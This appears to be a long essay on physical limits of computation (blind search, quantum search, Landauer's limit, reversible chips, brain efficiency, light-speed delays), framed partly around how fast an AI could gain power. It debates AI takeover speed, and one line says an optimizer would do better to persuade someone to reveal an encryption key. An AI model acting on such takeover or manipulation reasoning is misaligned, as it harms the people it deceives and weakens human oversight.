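The exact average is about 0.8 bits higher than log₂ N. Doubling the search speed adds one bit, since log₂ 2N = log₂ N + 1, so a machine a trillion times faster gains only about 40 bits. Luck is unlikely to add much either, because the chance of beating log₂ N by ten bits or more is less than one in a thousand.

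The limits on computing speed therefore limit how many trials a blind search can run, even if each trial takes only one operation. The largest possible search would use the whole universe, which Lloyd estimated in *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002) can have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits. A rough calculation gives the same order of magnitude. The matter within about 14 billion light-years has a mass of around 10⁵² kilograms, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. At 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second for each kilogram, the total is 2 × 10¹²⁰.

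| Searcher | Operations | Most bits from blind search |
|---|---|---|
| One kilogram for one second | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 168 |
| A computer with the Earth's mass for one year | 10⁸³ | 276 |
| Bremermann's threshold | 10⁹³ | 309 |
| The observable universe so far | 10¹²⁰ | 399 |

A search using the whole universe for its entire history gains only about 230 bits over one using a kilogram for a second. Real searches would do worse, because scoring a candidate takes many operations. If it takes 10¹⁵, every figure in the last column falls by about 50 bits.

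Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, had already measured selection in bits. A secretary who picks one number from a directory of 50,000 makes a 15.6-bit selection. He also noted that a random source will produce any answer if it runs for long enough. He estimated that molecular collisions in a cubic centimetre of air, suitably coded, spell out a given 13-symbol equation over a hundred thousand times a second. Nobody can use this, because the same air produces every wrong equation just as often. Ashby concluded that the hard part of solving a problem is selecting the answer.

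### Does quantum computing raise the ceiling?

In *Transcomputational Problems*, a 2015 post on the blog Gödel's Lost Letter, the computer scientists Richard Lipton and Kenneth Regan objected that Bremermann had left out quantum computation. A quantum computer can search faster than by testing one candidate at a time, but the speedup has a known limit.

Suppose one of N candidates is correct and the only way to learn anything about a candidate is to test it. A quantum computer can hold all the candidates in superposition. Each has an amplitude, a number whose square gives the probability that a measurement will find that candidate. At the start, every amplitude is 1/√N. In 1996, Lov Grover found a way to increase the amplitude of the correct candidate. Each round of his method uses one test to reverse the sign of that amplitude, then reflects all the amplitudes about their average. At first,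 this increases the correct candidate's amplitude by about 2/√N per round. After about (π/4)√N rounds, the amplitude is close to 1 and a measurement will almost certainly find the correct candidate. With a million candidates, this takes about 785 tests, while an ordinary search takes 500,000 on average.

Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved that no quantum method can do fundamentally better. Imagine running a method that makes T tests on a problem in which no candidate is correct. In each test, the computer spreads a total probability of 1 over the N candidates. Over T tests the total is T, so at least one candidate receives no more than T/N. Now make that candidate the correct one. If its amplitude in test number t is aₜ, that test changes the computer's state by at most 2|aₜ|. The squares of these amplitudes add up to at most T/N, so a standard inequality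 (Cauchy–Schwarz) gives

total change ≤ 2 Σ|aₜ| ≤ 2√(T × T/N) = 2T/√N

If a quantum computer searching N candidates runs far fewer than √N tests, it ends in almost the same state whether or not there is a correct candidate, so no measurement can reliably distinguish the two cases. The number of tests needed must therefore grow at least in proportion to √N.

With T tests, a quantum computer can search about T² candidates, which doubles the bits from log₂ T to 2 log₂ T. The ceiling for 10¹²⁰ operations rises from 399 bits to about 800. But the rounds of Grover's algorithm, which makes this speedup possible, must run one after another. If k machines split the candidates and each performs T rounds, the total is about log₂ k + 2 log₂ T bits. Doubling the serial speed therefore adds two bits, while doubling the number of machines adds only one. Lloyd's one-kilogram laptop gets most of its throughput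 from about 10³¹ bits working in parallel. If each ran its own quantum search, a second of work would yield about 233 bits, compared with 168 for ordinary search and 337 for quantum search if all the operations could run in series.

### How structure gets past the ceiling

Suppose a control panel has 1,000 switches, and only one of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible settings is the best. If a lamp lights up only when every switch is right, a searcher has to try settings blindly, and trying them all would take about 10³⁰¹ trials. If a meter instead shows how many switches are right, the searcher can read it once, then flip each switch in turn and flip it back if the reading falls. Every switch is right after at most 1,001 readings. This result has an optimization power of 1,000 bits, about two and a half times as many bits as the whole universe could have achieved by blind search.

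The meter helps because its reading after each flip shows whether that switch is now right, so each flip provides one bit. In general, a searcher that learns about its goal only from N yes-or-no answers can gain at most about N bits, because those answers can distinguish only 2ᴺ cases. Blind search gains log₂ N bits because nearly all of its answers are "no", and a "no" to one candidate reveals almost nothing about the others.

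Ashby made a similar comparison for a system of 1,000 components with 100 settings each. At one trial per second, testing every combination would take about 3 × 10¹⁹⁹² years. A device that tests a million combinations every microsecond would reduce this to 3 × 10¹⁹⁸⁰ years, which he called "practically no change at all". If someone could set each component separately, 100,000 trials would be enough, which would take a little over a day at one per second. Ashby thought that many real systems, including economies, could be broken up in this way at least partly or temporarily, though he admitted nobody had explored the question adequately.

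Continuity is another kind of structure. If a small change in a design causes only a small change in its performance, a few trials reveal a lot about nearby designs. Ashby's example was aircraft design, where engineers can go almost straight to the best value of a variable, except near critical speeds where the airflow changes abruptly. Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, relies on continuity. It calculates how the score would respond to a small change in each variable, then adjusts all the variables at once in the direction that improves the score. For a score built from simple arithmetic, calculating all these responses takes only a few times as much work as calculating the score itself.

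Suppose each step of gradient descent halves the error in each of 1,000 continuous variables. After seven steps, each error is 1/128 of its original size. The fraction of the original range at least this close to the best point is (1/128)¹⁰⁰⁰, so the seven steps provide 7,000 bits. Each step provides 1,000 bits rather than one because it uses 1,000 numbers instead of a single yes or no, though few real problems allow every error to shrink this quickly.

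An optimizer that changes one variable at a time can get stuck below the best solution. In Bremermann's two-gene example, the combination 00 scores ½, 01 and 10 score 0, and 11 scores 1. From 00, either single change lowers the score, so a population that keeps only improvements will stay there until both genes change at once. He called this a point of stagnation. If each of 1,000 genes mutates with a probability of 1 in 1,000, a particular pair will mutate together about once in a million attempts, and a particular trio about once in a billion.

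He suspected that sexual reproduction evolved to get past such points, because it combines changes that different individuals have already made. When he and a programmer, S. Salaff, tested this idea on systems of linear equations, combining partial solutions gave no spectacular results. It worked better for minimizing a cost within fixed constraints. With four variables or fewer, it came close to the answer in a few seconds, but with eight the population drifted to one side and got stuck again. He also reported that another researcher's attempt to evolve a simple computer program had taken 1,000 times longer than pure chance. A method that relies on structure can do worse than blind search if the problem lacks that structure.

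Proof can remove the need for trials altogether. A computer could try a huge number of ways to place 31 dominoes on a chessboard with two opposite corners removed, but a short proof shows that no arrangement can cover the remaining 62 squares. Each domino covers one black and one white square, and opposite corners have the same colour, so the board has 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other.

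Testing whether a number is prime shows how much a better method can achieve. Dividing a 200-digit number by every smaller number up to its square root could take about 10¹⁰⁰ divisions, which is transcomputational, but an ordinary computer can settle the question quickly with better mathematics. *Transcomputational Problems* includes Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's story about his first program, which was meant to find a route for a knight to visit every square of a chessboard. He wrote it to try every move, then realized before running it that it would take about 10²⁵ years.

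Lipton and Regan added that people can often solve an easier problem instead. An answer close to the best may be good enough, and the cases that arise in practice may be easier than the general problem. Accepting any of the best 1,000 answers instead of only the best one reduces the optimization power required by about 10 bits.

### When there is no structure to use

Some problems are designed to have no known structure. A good cipher gives no sign that a guessed key is nearly right, so an attacker who cannot find a flaw has to try keys blindly. A kilogram of ordinary atoms performing 10⁴⁰ trials per second would take about 2 × 10²⁹ years on average to find a 256-bit key. Grover's method would reduce the work to about 3 × 10³⁸ rounds, but they would have to run almost entirely in series to get the full benefit. An optimizer trying to read an encrypted message would probably do better to look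 for a mistake in the software or persuade someone to reveal the key.

Nobody knows how many other problems are like this. The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve, and most computer scientists expect that the answer is no. Gödel's Lost Letter also describes a result by Larry Stockmeyer about certain logical formulas short enough to fit into eight lines of text. Any fixed circuit that can decide all of them must have more logic gates than there are atoms in the observable universe. But Lipton and Regan noted that this does not rule out a small program that solves every such formula anyone is likely to write down.

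### What a faster machine gains

Most problems probably lie somewhere between the lamp and the meter. Suppose the 1,000 switches form separate blocks, and the searcher can tell when a whole block is right but learns nothing about the individual switches in it. It then has to try every setting within each block.

| Switches in each block | Trials needed | Time at a billion trials per second |
|---|---|---|
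| 1 | 1,001 | 1 microsecond |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.1 milliseconds |
| 20 | 5 × 10⁷ | 0.05 seconds |
| 50 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 260 days |
| 100 | 10³¹ | 4 × 10¹⁴ years |
| 1,000 | 10³⁰¹ | 3 × 10²⁸⁴ years |

If the blocks are small, a machine twice as fast can set twice as many switches in the same time, so it gains twice as many bits. A blind searcher gains only one more bit from the same increase in speed. If the blocks are too large to search, doubling the speed only lets the machine handle blocks about one switch larger. Speed therefore helps an optimizer most when it has already found a way to divide its problem into small parts.

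Finding a way to shorten the search can help more than any possible increase in speed. If someone discovers that each block of 100 switches is really ten separate blocks of ten, the search becomes about 10²⁶ times shorter. A faster optimizer can also look for these discoveries faster, and speed may help it most there. No formula gives the size of that benefit, because it depends on how much structure the problem has and how hard that structure is to find.

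## How much energy must a computation turn into heat?

At 300 kelvin, slightly above room temperature, a computer must release at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat for each bit it erases, a minimum called the Landauer limit. A computer running on a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large power station, can therefore erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits per second. The limit does not apply to computations that erase nothing, so the minimum heat a machine must release depends on how much erasing it can avoid.

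### Landauer's argument

In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer considered a memory made of one particle that can sit in either of two valleys separated by a hill. The left valley represents 0 and the right represents 1. To reset the memory, the computer has to bring the particle to 1, whichever valley it starts in.

If an operator knew that the particle was on the left, they could push it up the hill and recover the same energy as it rolled down the other side. If they knew it was on the right, they could leave it alone. No energy would be lost in either case. But a computer normally applies the same procedure whatever the data, and Landauer showed that no single procedure can handle both cases without friction. Without friction, the laws of mechanics work equally well backwards, so the reset could be run in reverse. A particle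 at rest in the right valley would then have to end up sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right under exactly the same force. This is impossible, because its starting position and velocity determine its path. The reset therefore needs friction, which lets a particle that started on either side settle into the same final state.

The amount of heat follows from the entropy, S = k ln W, where W is the number of states the system could be in and k is Boltzmann's constant. Resetting a random bit halves W, so the entropy of the memory falls by k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. Heat Q that flows into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, and therefore

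Q ≥ kT ln 2

Other operations lose information too. An AND gate gives 1 if both of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. An output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs, so nobody can work backwards from it. If the inputs are random and the gate keeps only its output, it loses 1.19 bits on average and must release at least 0.82 kT. (Landauer gives 1.18 kT for a small machine that loses the same amount of information. He seems to have left out the factor of ln 2.)

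The limit is lower for data that follow a pattern. If every bit is already 1, resetting them all to 1 changes nothing and need not produce any heat. Landauer pointed out that a computer can produce less heat this way only if its designer knows the pattern and designs the reset procedure for it.

### Testing the limit

The heat from one erased bit is too small to measure directly, and nobody tested the limit for half a century. Physicists eventually stored a bit in the position of a particle large enough to film, which let them calculate the heat from the particle's path and the force on it at every moment.

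Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental verification of Landauer’s principle linking information and thermodynamics*, stored one bit in the position of a glass bead two thousandths of a millimetre wide, held in water. A laser that jumped between two points 10,000 times per second created two energy valleys, and the bit's value depended on which valley held the bead. To erase the bit, the team dimmed the laser, which lowered the barrier between the valleys from over 8 kT to 2.2 kT. They then moved the container so that the water dragged the bead towards the chosen side, and restored the barrier. They typically averaged the heat over more than 600 cycles. With longer cycles, the average approached the Landauer limit, and the excess shrank in proportion to 1/duration. Some individual cycles released less heat than the limit because random kicks from water molecules happened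 to push the bead the right way, but the average did not fall below the limit.

The bead ended up in the wrong valley at least 5% of the time. A reset that sometimes fails erases less information, so it can release less heat. The minimum heat is 0.37 kT at a 90% success rate, compared with 0.69 kT for a perfect reset, so the team had to correct for the failures.

Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, avoided this problem with a barrier of 13 kT. They photographed a fluorescent particle every 10 milliseconds and applied an electric force calculated from its position, which gave them almost complete control over the shape of the valleys. For very slow cycles, full erasure took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work, consistent with the predicted 0.69 kT. In a control, they lowered and raised the barrier in the same way but did not push the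 particle to either side. The particle could end in either valley, so no information was erased, and the work fell to 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. The control is the more persuasive result because it links the heat to the erasure rather than to the handling of the particle.

In 2016, Jeongmin Hong and colleagues found that erasing a bit stored in a tiny magnet at 300 kelvin released 44% more heat than the limit of kT ln 2. Michael Frank's review *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a 2012 experiment by Orlov and colleagues, who moved electric charge through a resistor without erasing any information and lost much less energy than that limit.

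Landauer's analysis left out memories whose two states have different entropies. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), another review, reports an experiment with unequal valleys in which erasure could take less than kT ln 2 of work. This is consistent with the second law of thermodynamics because a particle that moves to the wider valley gains entropy, which offsets part of the entropy lost in erasure. Moving the particle back to the narrow valley takes correspondingly more work.

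### Norton's objection

In *Eaters of the Lotus* (2005), the philosopher of physics John Norton argues that the standard proofs of the limit are mistaken because they count states incorrectly. A memory cell confines its particle to the left valley when it holds a 0 and to the right valley when it holds a 1. The standard proof treats a collection of such cells as though each particle could move between the valleys, but only a particle that can do so has the extra k ln 2 of thermodynamic entropy. Norton attributes the heat to the usual procedure, which lowers the barrier and lets the particle spread out before pushing it to one side. The proofs do not show that every possible procedure needs this wasteful step.

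Norton and John Earman had also complained of circularity. Physicists use Landauer's limit to explain why Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts fast molecules from slow ones, cannot break the second law, but they derive the limit from that same law. Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, accepted that the limit is more or less a restatement of the second law, but thought it still explained which step of the demon's work must give off heat.

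James Ladyman and colleagues tried to repair the proof in 2007 using a cycle. The particle starts out wandering between both valleys, and raising the barrier traps it in one of them, so the cell holds a random bit. The bit is reset to 1. The particle then expands back into both valleys while pushing on something, which can extract up to kT ln 2 of work from the surrounding heat. If the reset took less than kT ln 2 of work, repeating the cycle would turn heat into work forever.

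In *Waiting for Landauer* (2011), Norton rejected this as well. At the scale of single molecules, random jolts would disrupt every barrier and piston in the cycle. A step runs forwards reliably only if it dissipates energy, and odds of 19 to 1 in its favour require kT ln 19, or about 2.9 kT. The experiments cannot settle this, because they count only the work done on the particle and leave out the energy used by the laser, the camera and the computer.

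Norton's two criticisms seem to have opposite implications for speed. If the proofs fail, some procedure might erase a bit while releasing less than kT ln 2 of heat, though none of the experiments on symmetrical memories has found one. If he is right about the jolts, real machines must release more heat than Landauer thought. The limit remains a sensible minimum for a machine that erases bits in the ordinary way.

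### Erasing faster costs more

The experiments reached the limit only when they were run very slowly. According to Jun and colleagues' fit, a half-minute cycle used about twice the minimum energy, because of friction. If resetting a bit means dragging a particle over a distance Δx in a time τ, the drag is proportional to the speed, Δx/τ. The energy lost is the drag multiplied by the distance, so it grows as Δx²/τ, and halving the time doubles the extra heat.

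Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, calculated the least work W that can erase a bit in a time τ if the operator has full control over the forces:

ln 2 + σ²/2Dτ ≤ W/kT ≤ ln 2 + 2σ²/Dτ

Here σ² is the variance of the particle's position before the reset, and D measures how quickly the particle spreads by random motion. The two ends of the range differ by a factor of four because an operator in a hurry only has to move a particle in the wrong valley across the midpoint. This is half the distance to the centre of the other valley, so it produces a quarter as much heat from friction. Earlier experiments had produced three to six times as much extra heat as the best possible procedure.

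For Jun and colleagues' particle, σ²/D is nearly four seconds. Erasing the bit it stores in one second would take at least 2.5 kT, and erasing it in a nanosecond would take over a billion kT. A smaller memory can be erased much faster, since a particle that moves a thousandth of the distance can finish in a millionth of the time with the same extra heat.

Lower friction also helps, but it makes the memory lose heat more slowly. Dago and Bellon (2021), in *Dynamics of information erasure and extension of Landauer's bound to fast processes*, stored a bit in the position of a tiny, low-friction vibrating strip, which they could reset in milliseconds. Because the strip loses heat slowly, a fast reset warms it, just as quickly compressing air in a bicycle pump warms the air, and a warmer memory takes more energy to erase. Even if no heat escapes during the reset, squeezing two states into one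 takes kT instead of 0.69 kT, a modest increase for such a large gain in speed.

Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, used machine learning to find better ways to reset a similar strip. For a reset lasting one vibration, slightly under a millisecond, the learned procedure needed a quarter as much work as a simple one. In fast resets, it failed in 0.1% to 1% of attempts, while the simple procedure failed completely. The work needed still rose as fast resets got shorter, though more slowly than it did for slow resets.

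These results favour machines with many slow parts. Suppose N identical devices together erase R bits per second, and each is always busy. Each erasure can then take a time N/R. If the extra heat per erasure is bkT/τ, where b depends on the device, the total heat per second is

P = RkT(ln 2 + bR/N)

Doubling the number of devices and running each at half the speed keeps throughput the same and halves the extra heat. A designer with limited cooling would therefore give up serial speed to gain throughput.

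### Getting the heat out

A machine produces heat throughout its volume but can lose it only through its surface. Suppose the cooling system can remove 100 watts per square centimetre, roughly what a powerful processor chip gives off. At 300 kelvin, the machine can then erase at most 3.5 × 10²² bits per second per square centimetre of surface. A ten-centimetre cube has a surface of 600 square centimetres, so it could erase at most 2 × 10²⁵ bits per second.

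Lloyd estimated that a kilogram of ordinary atoms, which would fit in such a cube, could perform 10⁴⁰ operations per second. If each operation erased one bit, the cube would release 3 × 10¹⁹ watts, more than a hundred times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. For a machine that erases bits as it works, the heat limit is about 500 trillion times stricter than the limit on operations.

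Larger machines have more trouble shedding heat. If the cube's sides double in length, its volume grows eightfold but its surface only fourfold, so each cubic centimetre can erase bits only half as fast. Coolant channels inside the machine help, but they take up space, and the coolant still has to enter and leave through the surface. The machine could be spread out into thin sheets, but signals would then have to travel farther.

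In empty space, a machine can lose heat only by radiation. At 300 kelvin, a square centimetre of a perfectly black surface radiates 0.046 watts, enough to remove the heat from 1.6 × 10¹⁹ erasures per second. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature and the heat per erasure rises in proportion to temperature, so the number of erasures per second rises with the cube of temperature. A machine at 600 kelvin could erase bits eight times as fast as one at 300 kelvin, though each erasure would use twice the energy.

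### Why refrigeration does not help

The Landauer limit is lower at low temperatures, which seems to suggest that an engineer could beat it with a refrigerator. At 3 kelvin, erasing a bit releases only 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules, a hundredth of the figure at 300 kelvin. But the refrigerator has to move this heat from the cold machine to the warm surroundings. For heat Q, the second law requires work of at least

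Q × (T_warm/T_cold − 1)

which here is 99 times Q. The surroundings receive the original heat plus the work, a total of 100Q. This is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, exactly what the erasure would have released at 300 kelvin. The two temperatures always cancel in this way, and real refrigerators use more than the minimum, so refrigeration makes matters worse for a machine that already works at the limit.

Cooling can still help a machine that uses far more energy than the limit, because it reduces electrical resistance and thermal noise. A machine in deep space could also stay cold without a refrigerator, so each erasure at 3 kelvin would take a hundredth of the energy needed at 300 kelvin. But by the cube rule, it could erase only a millionth as many bits per second with the same surface area.

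### Computing without erasing

Reversible computing avoids the limit by never erasing anything. Landauer described a gate that writes the AND of two bits to a third bit and keeps the inputs, so the operation can be reversed. But he doubted that a useful computer could work this way, because it would have to keep a record of every step and its memory would soon fill up. Clearing the memory for the next job would erase about as many bits as an ordinary computer erases while it runs.

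Bennett found the solution in 1973. The computer records each step of the calculation on a history tape. It copies the answer to a blank tape, which erases nothing. It then runs the calculation backwards, using the history to undo each step, until the history tape is blank and only the input and the answer remain. If a calculation takes 10¹⁵ steps and produces a 1,000-bit answer, the user eventually has to erase only the answer, along with the input if nobody needs it.

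Running a calculation in reverse to clear its history roughly doubles the number of steps and needs enough memory for the full history. Bennett later showed how to save memory by taking more steps. For a calculation divided into 1,024 equal segments, the computer first runs to the halfway point and saves its state there. It continues to the end, then runs the first half in reverse to clear the saved state. The same method can be applied to each half, and so on down to single segments. Each level doubles the distance covered but triples the number of segment runs, so ten levels take 3¹⁰ = 59,049 runs, about 58 times as many as the original calculation. The computer never holds more than 11 saved states and the history of one segment.

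Such overheads can cancel the energy savings. If reversible operation requires 58 times as many steps, it saves energy only if each step releases less than 1/58 as much heat as an irreversible step. A reversible computer must also erase some information. It has to expel information about any errors it corrects, as Lloyd's laptop would. An optimizer that keeps observing the world has to erase old observations or keep adding memory.

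### Slower switching wastes less energy

Even if a computation loses no bits, moving charge through a circuit's resistance produces heat. An electronic circuit usually stores a bit as charge on a small capacitor of capacitance C, which it charges to a voltage V through wires and switches of resistance R. If the circuit connects the capacitor suddenly to the power supply, ½CV² of energy turns into heat, whatever the value of R.

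If the supply voltage instead rises gradually over a time t, the current is about CV/t. A current I through a resistance R produces heat at the rate I²R, so the total is

heat ≈ (CV/t)² × R × t = (RC/t) × CV²

Taking ten times as long to charge a capacitor wastes a tenth as much energy, a technique engineers call adiabatic switching. The rest of the energy stays in the circuit, which can return it to the supply when the capacitor discharges. This relationship holds when the charging time t is much longer than RC, roughly the time the capacitor would take to charge if connected suddenly.

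In an adiabatic machine, heat per operation rises in proportion to speed, so heat per second rises with the square of the speed. If an engineer runs four times as many devices at half the speed, heat per second stays the same and throughput doubles. If a conventional machine that fills its volume grows to ten times its length in every direction, it can lose 100 times as much heat, so its throughput rises by a factor of 100. An adiabatic machine of that size would have 1,000 times as many devices, each running at about a third of the old speed, so its throughput would rise by a factor of about 316. Reversible computing is therefore most valuable for very large machines working on problems that divide into many parallel parts, and it does little for a calculation in which every step has to wait for the one before.

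### What reversible chips have achieved

Engineers have known the theory for decades, but test chips that recover a useful amount of energy are recent. Most of the news is about Vaire Computing, a London company founded in 2021, where Frank now works. In May 2025, Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune that Vaire expected its components to halve the electricity needed for many computations, a claim nobody outside the company had yet verified.

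Vaire tested its first chip, Ice River, that August. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that the chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. According to Frank, it was the first chip to combine reversible logic with an oscillating on-chip power supply. Vaire presented its results at an industry conference in September. The company's abstract, AI Infra Summit's *Introduction to Near-Zero Energy Computing* (2025), claimed energy recovery "at the logic level".

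Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives recovery factors of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, at 500 million cycles per second. If the factor compares the energy of a conventional circuit with that of Ice River, 1.41 means a saving of 29%, which matches the Science News figure. But accounts disagree about whether the circuit with the 1.41 factor was an adder or a shift register, which moves bits without calculating anything. Hannah Earley, Vaire's co-founder, told eeNews Europe that the team had deliberately kept the logic simple and put most of its effort into the power supply. A second chip would focus on the logic.

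The saving is progress, but it is small compared with what the theory allows. According to Bérut and colleagues, ordinary digital circuits dissipate about 1,000 times the Landauer limit per logic operation, so a chip that saves 30% is still hundreds of times above it. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University who was not part of the work, told Science News that adiabatic computing is slow and that adding more chips to compensate would raise the cost. In *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, Peddie describes the company's early silicon as a proof of concept. Vaire plans a 2027 processor for running AI models.

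### Is the brain already near the limit?

In a 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell argued that evolution has brought the brain close to the physical limits. Gietelink Oldenziel's *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* summarizes the claim as saying that no physical machine could beat the brain on speed, energy efficiency or memory bandwidth without doing worse on another of the three. Cannell used this to argue against predictions of a very rapid AI takeover. If the brain does nearly as much thinking per joule as physics allows, an AI could not become vastly more capable overnight by redesigning itself. It would need much more hardware and energy, which take time to acquire.

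The brain appears to use far more energy than the Landauer limit requires. It uses about 20 watts and has around 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each synapse handles one signal per second, each signal uses 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules, about 70 million times the minimum needed to erase a bit at body temperature. Cannell's case therefore depends on showing that the practical limit is far higher than kT ln 2. He argued that a synapse performs the equivalent of a multiplication, which involves many bits, and that a useful computer also has to switch reliably and send signals along wires.

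His argument about switching is that thermal noise can flip a bit held by an energy barrier of height E, with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT) per attempt. Keeping errors below one in 10¹⁵ requires a barrier of about 35 kT, or 50 times the Landauer limit. If the machine loses this energy at every switch, the realistic minimum is around 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit.

A machine needs the energy barrier, but it does not have to turn the energy spent raising it into heat. Jun and colleagues' barrier was 13 kT high, yet erasing the bit took only 0.71 kT, because they recovered nearly all the energy they spent on raising and lowering the barrier. Their cycles were very slow, but Dago and Bellon's strip had a barrier of about 18 kT, and by their fit a reset with two five-millisecond stages took only about 1.2 kT. A nerve impulse lasts roughly a millisecond, so the brain's speed does not explain why it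 would have to lose the barrier's full energy as heat. Nobody has shown that a complete computer could recover its energy this well.

Cannell modelled a signal in a wire as a series of short hops, each using the energy of a reliable bit, so the total energy grows with the wire's length. This model gives roughly the right answer for present chips. A typical wire one millimetre long has a capacitance of about 2 × 10⁻¹³ farads, and charging it to one volt takes 10⁻¹³ joules.

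But that figure assumes a one-volt signal, which physics does not require. Thermal noise on such a wire is about 0.14 millivolts, so a 10-millivolt signal would be about 70 times stronger than the noise, and it would use 10,000 times less energy than a one-volt signal. Chips use higher voltages because ordinary transistors need them to switch cleanly, which is a limit of that technology. Optical fibres also carry signals for kilometres with losses per nanometre far below the minimum the hopping model allows. The critics seem to me clearly right about wires.

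Yudkowsky objected more directly that, to send one signal, nerve cells release thousands of neurotransmitter molecules and let thousands of ions through their membranes, then spend energy pumping them back. He found it implausible that such a process could be within a factor of ten of the thermodynamic limit. Cannell's defenders can answer that using many molecules makes the signal more precise by averaging out noise, but this does not explain why the cell has to lose all the energy involved.

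The brain may well be close to the best that evolution could build from salt water, membranes and proteins. It could still be far from the limits of physics, so machines made of other materials might do far better.

Even if Cannell were right about efficiency, his conclusion about takeover would not follow from that alone, because a rapid takeover would also depend on how much energy an AI could already use. A single large data centre can draw a gigawatt, which is 50 million times the power of a human brain, so an AI system running there that was only as efficient as the brain could still do the work of 50 million people.

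## How does the speed of light limit a machine spread over space?

Spreading a machine out makes it easier to cool, but signals then take longer to travel between its parts. If two parts must exchange a signal and a reply within a time t, they can be at most ct/2 apart, where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second.

### The size rule

A signal takes at least d/c to cover a distance d, and the reply takes at least as long again. Both fit into the time t only if 2d/c ≤ t, so

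d ≤ ct/2

Two parts of a machine can be at most 150,000 kilometres apart if one needs a reply from the other within a second. The limit is 150 kilometres for a reply within a millisecond and 15 centimetres for a reply within a nanosecond.

A faster machine must therefore be smaller if it is to keep working as a single unit. If every part has to receive a signal from every other part once per step, doubling the number of steps per second halves the machine's maximum width, which cuts its maximum volume to an eighth. At the same density, the machine has an eighth as many parts, each working twice as fast, so its throughput falls to a quarter.

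Real signals usually travel slower than light in a vacuum. Light in a glass fibre moves at about two-thirds of that speed, and cables seldom follow the shortest route. The table gives one-way delays, and its last column shows how long the vacuum delay would seem to a mind running a million times faster than a human mind.

| Distance | Delay in a vacuum | Delay in fibre | As it would seem at a million times human speed |
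|---|---|---|---|
| 30 centimetres | 1 nanosecond | 1.5 nanoseconds | 1 millisecond |
| 300 metres (a large data centre) | 1 microsecond | 1.5 microseconds | 1 second |
| 1,000 kilometres | 3.3 milliseconds | 5 milliseconds | 56 minutes |
| Half-way round the Earth | 67 milliseconds | about 100 milliseconds | 18.5 hours |
| The Moon | 1.3 seconds | – | 15 days |
| Mars, depending on its orbit | 3 to 22 minutes | – | 6 to 42 years |

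A straight line through the Earth would cut the 67 milliseconds to 43, but light and radio waves cannot take that path. Sandberg also considered wormholes, shortcuts that would join two distant places. General relativity seems to allow them if something with negative energy holds them open, though one theorem appears to rule them out under fairly ordinary assumptions. Nobody has found one, so it seems reasonable to treat the delays in the table as fixed.

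### How long a delay seems to a fast thinker

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), pointed out that light is about a million times faster than a jet plane. To a mind running a million times faster than ours, sending a message to the other side of the world would therefore seem to take about as long as flying there seems to take us. Bostrom expected fast minds that needed to talk often to move into the same building.

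Cannell (2011), in *Subjective relativity time dilation and divergence*, made the same comparison. He noted that such a mind could not browse the web in the usual way, because a distant site would take a day or two to answer, and it would do better to keep a copy of most of the internet nearby. At a billion times human speed, light would cover only 30 centimetres in each second of the mind's own time, and messages across the internet would take years. (Cannell gives 300 centimetres, which is ten times too high.)

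The brain has a similar problem, because its signals are slow too. The fastest nerve fibres carry them at about 100 metres per second. To compare machines of different sizes and speeds, Sandberg divided the time a signal takes to cross a system by the time of one basic step:

S = length / (signal speed × step time)

For a brain 0.1 metres long with a step time of a millisecond, S is about 1, which means a signal can cross the brain in roughly the time a nerve cell takes to fire.

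A machine a million times faster than a human brain has a step time of a nanosecond. Light is three million times faster than a nerve signal, so the machine can be three times as long as a brain and still have the same S. A human brain is about 15 centimetres from front to back, so the machine can be up to about half a metre across. At a thousand times human speed it could be 450 metres across, the size of a large data centre, and at a billion times it would have to fit into about half a millimetre.

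A human mind acts as a whole over a few tenths of a second. Sandberg calculated that a software mind running at that pace could extend about 30,000 kilometres before signal delays slowed it down. This figure allows a tenth of a second for a signal to travel one way, so the distance halves if the mind has to wait for a reply. Bostrom considered a brain in which any two parts must be able to exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds. He calculated that such a brain can fill at most 0.11 cubic metres if it is made of nerve cells, but could be as large as a dwarf planet if it is electronic.

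These calculations show a trade-off between size and speed. A machine can think at human speed with a planet's worth of hardware, or a million times faster with about as much hardware as fits in a large box. A planet-sized machine can also run a million times faster than a brain, but the speed of light then prevents it from being a single mind in the way a brain is.

### Why compact machines suit serial work

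To measure how parallel a computer has to be, Lloyd used nearly the same ratio, the time light takes to cross the machine divided by the time a bit takes to flip. The table compares his one-kilogram laptop with other machines, assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in all of them except the brain.

| Machine | Steps completed during one crossing |
|---|---|
| Lloyd's one-kilogram black hole | 0.2 |
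| A 2-centimetre chip at 3 billion cycles per second | 0.2 |
| A human brain | 1 |
| A 300-metre data centre of such chips | 3,000 |
| A 10-centimetre computer of ordinary atoms at Lloyd's limit | 300,000 |
| Lloyd's laptop | 10¹⁰ |
| Sandberg's planet-sized computer | 4 × 10¹⁰ |
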